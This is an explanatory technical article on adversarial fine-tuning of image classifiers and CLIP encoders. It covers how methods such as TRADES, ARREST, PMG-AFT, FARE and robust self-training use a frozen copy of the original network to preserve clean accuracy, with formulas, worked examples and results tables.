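# Using a frozen copy of the original model to keep clean accuracy during adversarial fine-tuning

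## Why does adversarial fine-tuning lower accuracy on ordinary images?

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training of an already trained neural network on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered, to keep the network's answers correct when somebody tampers with the input. Researchers apply it mostly to image classifiers and to image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other software can use. It makes networks much harder to fool, but afterwards they usually make more mistakes on ordinary, unaltered images. One way to reduce this loss of accuracy is to keep a frozen copy of the original network and train the new one to stay close to it.

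### Attacks, and the training that resists them

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost identical to a natural one but that a network gets wrong. For images, the attacker usually has a perturbation limit, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as eight steps, a change people rarely notice. Researchers usually test at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and at 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

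Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on images that an attacker has changed within a set limit. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, the one undefended CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero when the limit is 8/255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence into a single formula that later work still follows:

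$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image drawn from the data 𝒟, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible, on average over the data. If the loss is small for every allowed δ, no attack within the limit can succeed.

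Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeated small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

At each step the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The operation Π then clips any pixel that has gone past the limit. With a limit of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps but go no further. Adversarial training runs this loop on every batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked images as usual. With ten PGD steps, a common choice, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

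Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better.

### Why a robustness figure needs the name of its attack

That conjecture was only partly correct. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network, because a weak attack misses changes to an image that a stronger one would find. Every such measurement is therefore an upper bound on the network's real robustness.

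Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits (the scores it gives each class before they become probabilities) by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but can leave PGD with no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. At the original scale, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. After they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

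Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves at fixed checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled; the search then resumes from the best point so far. APGD-DLR uses the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

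$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here c is the logit of the correct class, r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and s₁ and s₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The ratio is negative while the classifier is right and turns positive once a wrong class has the highest logit. Any constant that multiplies all the logits cancels out. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes its predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

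Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 of the models.

The choice of attack can change which network is more accurate. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack for the same ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images, at 4/255. A WideResNet-50-2 gets 48.4% against 100 steps of PGD, and XCiT-S12, a much smaller transformer, gets 46.0%. Against AutoAttack, XCiT-S12 is ahead, with 43.1% to the WideResNet's 42.4%. A difference of 0.7 points on 1,000 images is weak evidence by itself, but XCiT-S12 is also ahead in RobustBench's own entries, with 41.78% to 40.60%.

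Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, can reduce robust accuracy further. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, therefore accepts outside evaluations and ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, so it loses first place.

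### How much clean accuracy the defence costs

The leaderboard understates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the networks it lists also differ in size and training data. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry had a clean accuracy only 1.1 points below that of the undefended network on the same list, but it is a far larger network and its training used 300 million extra synthetic images. The top ImageNet entry was 2.1 points above the undefended network on its list, but it is a large transformer (Swin-L) and the undefended network is a much smaller ResNet-50.

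*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes the fairer comparison for almost all of RobustBench's models. It compares each defended network's clean accuracy with the published accuracy of the same architecture, or a close relative, after ordinary training. The table shows the leaders from RobustBench's separate lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and from Croce and colleagues for ImageNet. The last column gives Bunzel's mean gap.

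| Data and limit | Leader, clean accuracy | Leader, AutoAttack accuracy | Undefended network on the list, clean accuracy | Mean gap to matched undefended networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.67% | none listed | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | −8.52 points |

The ImageNet gap is the most trustworthy of the three, because Bunzel found an exact architectural match for all 30 models. On CIFAR-10 he found exact matches for only 41 of 96, which give a similar gap, −7.92. On CIFAR-100 the ten exact matches give a smaller gap, −13.96. All these averages include networks from as far back as 2018 or 2019, but the mean clean accuracy of defended ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, partly because architectures improved.

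The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard also misses some later progress. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for a large vision transformer trained on real and synthetic images for 10,000 epochs. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the leaderboard's undefended network, but 3.7 points below the best undefended CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's comparison, 99.5%.

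The min-max formula partly explains the drop in accuracy. Its loss contains only attacked images, and minimizing it pushes the network to give the same answer throughout the box of allowed changes around each image. A faint texture may predict the class very well on ordinary photographs, but the network can't rely on it if a change of a few steps per pixel can erase it. Mądry and colleagues also found that resisting strong attacks takes a considerably larger network than classifying clean images does. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, according to which the trade-off is inherent and better training can't remove it. The gains from synthetic data suggest that at least some of the measured gap came from too little data.

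### What fine-tuning can lose besides

Most of the networks in these comparisons were trained on attacked images from the start. Fine-tuning instead begins with a network that already performs well on clean images, which should be an advantage. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) chose it for that reason in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They wanted to narrow a large gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, citing 95.37% for an ordinary network and 85.57% for a leading defended one.

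The advantage wears off as training goes on. Suzuki and colleagues study an image's latent representation, or embedding, which is the vector a network computes before the final classification step. During adversarial fine-tuning, the embeddings of unmodified images gradually move away from those of the original network. The distance between the two embeddings of the same unmodified image is the clean-input drift. They compare this drift to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task loses its ability at an earlier one. Here the earlier task is classifying clean images and the new one is classifying attacked images.

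This drift may do modest harm to a classifier whose fine-tuning data cover everything it will have to recognise, because training on the labels keeps correcting the drift. The risk is greater for a network that learned from far more than the fine-tuning set contains, and CLIP is the main example.

### CLIP and the systems built on it

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, that produce vectors in the same space. Its developers trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and captions, so that a picture and a text with similar content land close together. This makes zero-shot classification possible, that is, sorting images into classes on which nobody trained the network. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write it as follows, with φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for a short text such as "A photo of" followed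 by the name of class k:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k}\; \cos\left(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\right), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

The cosine measures the angle between an image vector and a text vector and ignores their lengths. The model predicts the class whose text vector is closest in direction to the image vector. Users can change the set of classes just by writing new class names.

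LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two large vision-language models that answer questions about pictures, both join CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Their developers froze the encoder and trained only the part that connects the two. This saves a lot of computation because the encoder has already learned from 400 million image-text pairs, but the rest of the system then depends on the exact vectors the original encoder produces.

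Undefended CLIP is as easy to fool as any other image network. One obvious fix is to fine-tune its image encoder adversarially on ImageNet with the class labels, as TeCoA does. The training loss then constrains the encoder only with respect to ImageNet's 1,000 class names, so it doesn't control how the encoder represents pictures of other things. Schlarmann and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy on other datasets fell significantly. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so fine-tuning can change the length arbitrarily. This is a problem for vision-language models because they use the raw vector, including its length. When Schlarmann and colleagues put an encoder fine-tuned this way at 4/255 into LLaVA, its average score on unmodified images across four captioning and question-answering tests fell from 76.2 to 55.2.

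Retraining the part of LLaVA that connects the image encoder to the language model could repair the damage from altered embedding lengths. But Schlarmann and colleagues see no easy way to fix the distortion of classes outside ImageNet as long as the training relies on ImageNet's labels, so they look for a way to make the encoder robust without changing its output on clean images.

### The original network as a teacher

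Using a frozen copy of the original model to keep clean accuracy is a form of knowledge distillation, which was first developed to make networks smaller. In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to reproduce the output or internal representation of a large trained network, the teacher, on each training example. The teacher's output contains more information than a label. For a photograph of a husky, a good classifier's logits are high for "dog", lower for "wolf" and much lower for "truck", and the student learns from all of them. In adversarial fine-tuning, the student usually starts as an exact copy of the teacher, because the goal is no longer to shrink the network.

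The frozen clean teacher is the original, undefended network with its weights fixed. The student trains on attacked images with a loss that grows with the distance between what it computes for an attacked image and what the teacher computes for the unmodified one.

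## What is matched to what?

Methods that keep the original network as a teacher share one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(s_\theta(x+\delta),\; t(x)\big)\Big]$$

θ stands for the student's weights and δ, as before, for the attacker's change. The task loss is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and some methods leave it out. The second term, the matching loss, measures the distance D between the student's result for the attacked image, $s_\theta(x+\delta)$, and a target, t(x). The weight λ sets how strongly the matching loss pulls the student toward the target, and setting λ to zero leaves ordinary adversarial training.

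Using this formula requires five choices: whether the target comes from a frozen network or the student itself, whether the target is computed from the clean or the attacked image, whether to compare logits or latent representations, how to measure the distance, and which loss the training attack maximises. The value of λ means little outside its own paper because it depends on the scale of D.

### Targets that move with the student

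The matching term is older than its use with a frozen teacher in adversarial fine-tuning. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, pointed out a gap in ordinary adversarial training. The network receives the same label for a clean image and its attacked copy, but nothing tells it that the copy is closer to its original than to any other picture of the same class. They added a term that does:

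$$J(\mathbb{M},\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\, f(\tilde{x}^{(i)};\theta)\big)$$

𝕄 is a batch of m clean images $x^{(i)}$ with their attacked versions $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$, and J is the label loss on both kinds of image. f gives the logits, and L is an L2 loss, which grows with the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked logits. Both sets of logits come from the network being trained, so each update changes the target as well as the student.

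This gives the optimiser two ways to shrink the distance. Suppose a two-class network gives a clean image logits of 8 and 1, and its attacked copy 4 and 3. The matching loss falls to zero if both end up at 6 and 2, but the correct class then leads by only 4 on the clean image, down from 7. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that logit pairing mainly lowers the clean image's logit for the correct class and raises the others. Results from Kannan and colleagues are consistent with this. Pairing the logits of randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes, also gave high robustness on two datasets of digits, and on one of them a simple penalty on the size of the logits did even better. Stronger attacks later broke logit pairing on ImageNet.

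Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the matching term a theoretical basis. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that an allowed change can flip the answer. Reducing the natural error takes labels. For the boundary error it is enough to check whether the network's answer changes under attack. Their method, TRADES, therefore uses the label only on the clean image. In the form that *SORA* (2026) gives, it is:

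$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula λ divides, so 1/λ does the work of λ in the general objective. Here f gives class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

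The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) between two predicted distributions is zero when they agree and grows as Q gives less probability to classes that are likely under P. It is not symmetric, and papers differ on whether they use the prediction for the attacked image as P or Q. Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

TRADES lets the trainer choose a point on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it doesn't keep the clean accuracy of an ordinary network. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 for a small network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. They measured robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, just under 8/255.

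Their toy example explains the direction of the change. A line is cut into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. An attacker can push any point into the next strip, so a classifier that labels every point correctly has 100% error under attack. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and no attack can raise its error. As the weight on the matching term grows, TRADES tends towards the constant classifier. When the target is the student's own output, a student that gives the same output for every input has a matching loss of zero, and only the label loss penalizes it.

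### Freezing the target

That failure also occurs in practice when there are no labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, wanted to use unlabelled images for adversarial training and tried two kinds of target. Their online target is close to the matching term in TRADES:

$$\mathcal{L}^{OT}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\sup_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

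$N_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of images within the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ around x. $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that the optimiser treats as constant during the update, so the target doesn't change within a step, but the next step uses a new copy. When Uesato and colleagues trained on unlabelled images without holding $\hat\theta$ constant, and without targets that stayed fixed throughout training, the network learned to give every class the same probability. Its accuracy on test images was close to chance, even without an attack.

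Their alternative is a fixed target. They first train a base classifier in the ordinary way on the labelled images, then use its predicted class $\hat{y}(x)$ as the label for each unlabelled one:

$$\mathcal{L}^{FT}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\sup_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{xent}\big(\hat{y}(x),\, p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

Here xent is the cross-entropy loss. Giving every image the same answer no longer brings the loss to zero, because the target differs from image to image. Uesato and colleagues expect that, with enough unlabelled data, the result will be a smoothed version of the base classifier that agrees with it on clean images and keeps the same answer near each one. The base classifier is already a frozen clean teacher here, though it provides only a class label for each image.

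The comparison of the two targets on CIFAR-10 used 4,000 labelled images and up to 32,000 unlabelled ones, and measured robust accuracy against a 20-step attack at 8/255. Fixed targets did clearly better with many unlabelled images and about equally well with few. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the two performed similarly throughout. This is modest evidence for freezing, because the fixed-target version also replaced probabilities with a single class.

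*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) has a version that keeps the probabilities. On labelled images its objective uses the TRADES term, with the student's own clean prediction as the target. On unlabelled images the target is the prediction of a fixed, ordinarily trained model, $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$:

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\tilde{x}_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta_{\text{std}}}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

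The weight β has the same role as λ, and $\tilde{x}_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked version of the unlabelled image $\tilde{x}$. Later fine-tuning methods build on a similar term, but start the student as a copy of the teacher.

### The image the teacher receives

ARREST, the method of Suzuki and colleagues, gives the teacher the clean image:

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta_r),y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x+\delta;\theta_r),\,h(x;\theta_s^*)\big)$$

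$L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy on the label, h is the part of the network that computes the latent representation, $\theta_r$ are the student's weights and $\theta_s^*$ the teacher's. The teacher has no defence against attacks, but it only processes clean images, so the student's target is the output of an accurate network on the kind of input it was trained on.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, chose differently for CLIP. Their method, PMG-AFT, gives the attacked image to both networks:

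$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(P_{\text{adv}},y) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{ori-adv}}) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}})$$

$P_{\text{adv}}$ is the student's class probabilities for the attacked image, and $P_{\text{ori-adv}}$ is the frozen original CLIP's probabilities for the same image. $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the student's probabilities for the clean image. The last term is similar to the one in TRADES, and its target changes as the student trains. Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1.

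The teacher term in this formula can't make a network robust on its own, because an exact copy of the original CLIP would reduce it to zero on every image, attacked or not, and would be as easy to fool as before. The term can only pull the student back towards the original, so the robustness has to come from the label loss and the TRADES-style term. The ablation in the same paper fits this reading. Adding the teacher term to the label loss raised average clean accuracy by 11.3 points, but raised robust accuracy against ten steps of PGD at 1/255 by only 1.5. Still, the attack targets the student, so the frozen CLIP may classify some of the attacked images correctly, and its output on those images is a useful target.

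### Logits or latent representations

A network's last layer discards information. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, it maps several hundred numbers to ten logits, so many different latent representations give the same logits. Matching logits therefore still allows the student's representation to change in any way that doesn't affect them. Matching the representation itself prevents this. The difference should matter more for CLIP, because its logits depend on the list of class names.

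Results conflict on whether matching representations or logits works better. On CIFAR-10, Suzuki and colleagues reached 88.52% clean accuracy and 50.20% under AutoAttack at 8/255 by matching latent representations, against 87.45% and 49.62% with logits. The gap is small, and the two runs used very different weights, 50 for the representations and 1 for the logits. Wang and colleagues found the reverse for CLIP. The table shows their averages over 16 datasets, with robust accuracy measured against ten-step PGD at 1/255.

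| PMG-AFT variant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KL divergence | 55.71% | 31.95% |
| Output layer, L2 distance | 48.21% | 27.23% |
| Latent representation, cosine distance | 52.98% | 24.53% |
| Latent representation, L2 distance | 38.32% | 22.90% |

The order may have reversed because the two experiments give the teacher different inputs. An attack can move an undefended encoder's embedding a long way, and a student trained to match the whole embedding of an attacked image copies this displacement. But the experiments also differ in network and data, so they can't show which difference reversed the order.

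### How to measure the distance

ARREST uses what Suzuki and colleagues call the angular distance:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

The angular distance ignores the lengths of the vectors, like the cosine in zero-shot classification. It never exceeds 1, which helps explain why its weight is as high as 50. Because of the absolute value, it also treats vectors that point in opposite directions as identical, but a student that starts as a copy of its teacher is unlikely to produce vectors opposite to the teacher's. The choice of distance hardly mattered in their tests, where mean squared error and mean absolute error gave clean and robust accuracies within about 0.2 points of those from the angular distance.

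That result comes from a classifier that trains its own last layer along with the rest. Ignoring length is riskier for an encoder that other systems use unchanged, because LLaVA and OpenFlamingo depend on the raw vector. FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, therefore uses the squared Euclidean distance, which grows with any difference in direction or length:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

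Here z is the attacked image, φ is the student, and $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original CLIP image encoder, which receives the clean image. There is no task loss, so training doesn't need labels or a value for λ.

### What the training attack maximises

During training, the attack can maximise either the classification loss or the matching loss, which measures how far the student is from its target. ARREST and PMG-AFT maximise the classification loss. In ARREST, PGD maximises only the cross-entropy, although the student trains on both the cross-entropy and the matching loss. Another image within the perturbation limit may therefore move the student further from the teacher's representation. TRADES and FARE maximise the matching loss, so the attack needs no label.

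In TRADES, the matching loss is lowest at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding a little random noise to the image before the first step. But Uesato and colleagues found that if the noise happens to make the network more confident in its answer than it was on the clean image, the gradient of the KL divergence pushes the confidence higher still, and the attack moves away from a mistake. They got better results by running an ordinary PGD attack with the network's own predicted class as the label. With a frozen teacher, the gradient at the clean image is still zero at the start of fine-tuning, when student and teacher are identical, but not once the student has drifted.

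### Why one term can serve two aims

FARE has to keep clean embeddings where they were and also stop attacks from moving them, and it does both with one distance. Write L for the worst-case squared distance in its formula. The clean image is itself one of the images the attacker may choose, with a change of zero, so its distance can't exceed the maximum:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2 \;\le\; L$$

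The left side is the squared clean-input drift. The triangle inequality then limits how far an attack can move the student's own embedding. The way from the student's clean embedding to its attacked one is no longer than a detour through the teacher's embedding, and neither leg of that detour exceeds √L:

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2 + \|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)-\phi(x)\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{L}$$

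In an example with two-number embeddings, the teacher's embedding of the clean image is (3, 4). The student's is (3.3, 3.9) for the clean image and (2, 4.5) for the worst attacked one. L is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and the squared drift of the student's clean embedding is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, well below L. The attack shifts the student's embedding by √(1.3² + 0.6²) = 1.43, which is below the bound of 2√1.25 = 2.24.

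For zero-shot classification the drift matters through the cosines with the text vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the drift changes any such cosine by at most

$$\min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\;\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

In the example this comes to about 0.12. Suppose the text vectors for two class names are (4, 3) and (0, 1). The teacher's cosines with them are 0.96 and 0.80, so it chooses the first class. The student's cosines are 0.97 and 0.76 for the clean image, so it also chooses the first class, but they are 0.87 and 0.91 for the attacked image, so it switches to the wrong one. A modest L therefore preserved only the clean answer here. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how close the nearest competing class is to the correct one, and L has to be small compared with that gap.

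The argument also applies only to the true maximum, whereas PGD finds an approximation that may be too low. It holds for the training images but isn't guaranteed for new ones. It requires the attack to maximise the matching loss, so it doesn't cover ARREST or PMG-AFT. Suzuki and colleagues measure the drift separately and replace the attack on an image with random noise when that image's drift passes a threshold. The bound on the attack's shift also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and neither the KL divergence nor ARREST's angular distance does.

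Even where the argument applies, it can be loose. In the example, L would have allowed a squared drift more than twelve times as large as the actual one. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, keep FARE's loss and add an explicit limit on the drift, a fraction ρ of the squared length of the teacher's embedding:

$$\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2} \;\le\; \rho$$

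The table shows what the methods do for each of the five choices. ARREST and PMG-AFT also train on the labels, while FARE and LORE use no labels.

| Method | Source of the target | Image behind the target | Quantity compared | Distance | Training attack maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues | student itself | clean | logits | L2 | label loss |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | student itself | clean | class probabilities | KL divergence | matching loss |
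| Fixed targets, Uesato and colleagues | frozen base classifier | clean | predicted class | cross-entropy | matching loss |
| ARREST, Suzuki and colleagues | frozen clean teacher | clean | latent representation | angular | label loss |
| PMG-AFT, Wang and colleagues | frozen clean teacher | attacked | class probabilities | KL divergence | label loss |
| FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues | frozen clean teacher | clean | latent representation | squared Euclidean | matching loss |
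| LORE, Khodabandeh and colleagues | frozen clean teacher | clean | latent representation | squared Euclidean, with a limit on drift | matching loss |

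## Why might a teacher with no robustness help, and when must it fail?

A frozen clean teacher can help even though its own accuracy under attack is close to zero. ARREST and FARE run the teacher only on clean images, so its behaviour under attack never affects the loss. The teacher supplies the target output for each image, and robustness comes from the training attack, because the student has to produce that same output for the attacked version. This explanation doesn't cover PMG-AFT, whose teacher also processes attacked images.

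### Why correct extra data can raise the error

The best-developed theory of this idea concerns robust self-training. An ordinary network labels extra images, and a second network trains adversarially on both these and the original labelled images. The fixed-target method of Uesato and colleagues is an example.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, analyses the method in linear regression. It first proves that, without a teacher, training on added perturbed examples can raise the error on clean inputs, even when every added example has the correct target and a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists.

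In this model the target is a weighted sum of the input's numbers, $y = x^\top\theta^*$, without noise. There are more weights than training examples, so many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the learner picks the shortest. Its error on clean inputs is

$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

Σ is the covariance of the inputs, which measures how much they vary in each direction. An error in the weights increases prediction error more in directions where the inputs vary a lot, but the preference for short vectors doesn't depend on this variation.

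Their example has three weights. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The shortest weight vector that fits is (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1, changes the shortest fitting vector to (0.5, 0.5, 1). This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error of 0.5 in the second, which was correct before. If the variance of the inputs is 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, the clean error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

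The harm disappears when the labelled and added examples together span every direction, which suggests that more data should reduce it. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues used more labelled images.

### Staying close to the teacher on unlabelled inputs

Robust self-training keeps all the constraints that robustness imposes. Among the predictors that satisfy them, it chooses the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the teacher's:

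$$\hat\theta_{\text{rst}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(x^\top\theta_{\text{std}} - x^\top\theta)^2\big] \;:\; x_i^\top\theta = y_i,\;\; x_{\text{adv}}^\top\theta = x^\top\theta\Big\}$$

$\theta_{\text{std}}$ is the teacher. The first constraint applies to every labelled example, and the second to every input x and every allowed perturbation $x_{\text{adv}}$ of it. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that

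$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) \le L_{\text{std}}(\theta_{\text{std}}) \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{rob}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) = L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})$$

where $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the error under the worst allowed perturbation. The student is at least as accurate as its teacher on clean inputs, and attacks don't raise its error at all. The theorem requires no robustness of the teacher, whose own error under attack can be arbitrarily large.

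In the example, suppose attackers can shift inputs only along (1, 1, −1), which leaves the true predictions unchanged. A robust student that fits the labelled example must have a third weight of 1, and first and second weights that add to 1. The closest such vector to the teacher, with directions weighted by Σ, is (0.91, 0.09, 1). Its clean error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the teacher and 2.75 for the network trained without a teacher.

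In general, the weight vectors that satisfy the constraints form a flat surface that contains the true weights. The student is the point on that surface nearest to the teacher, with distance measured in the same way as the clean error. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the teacher to the true weights is the squared distance from the teacher to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the true weights (here, 1 = 0.91 + 0.09). The student therefore can't be further from the true weights than the teacher is.

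The assumptions are strong. The true relation is linear and noiseless, no perturbation changes the right answer, the teacher fits every labelled example exactly, and there are infinitely many unlabelled inputs. Another assumption is that the student satisfies the robustness constraints perfectly, which adversarially trained networks are far from doing on new images.

A teacher that fits the labelled examples exactly adds nothing to their labels, so in this model all its help comes from unlabelled inputs. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a gain when the student trains only on the teacher's own labelled images, as in basic ARREST. Matching embeddings may still help there, because an embedding contains more information than a label, but the theorem doesn't cover that effect.

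### Robust self-training on real images

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images labeled by an ordinary classifier. The table shows their results for a Wide ResNet-28-10.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the teacher's labels | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
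| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, with the teacher's labels | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with the teacher's labels | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

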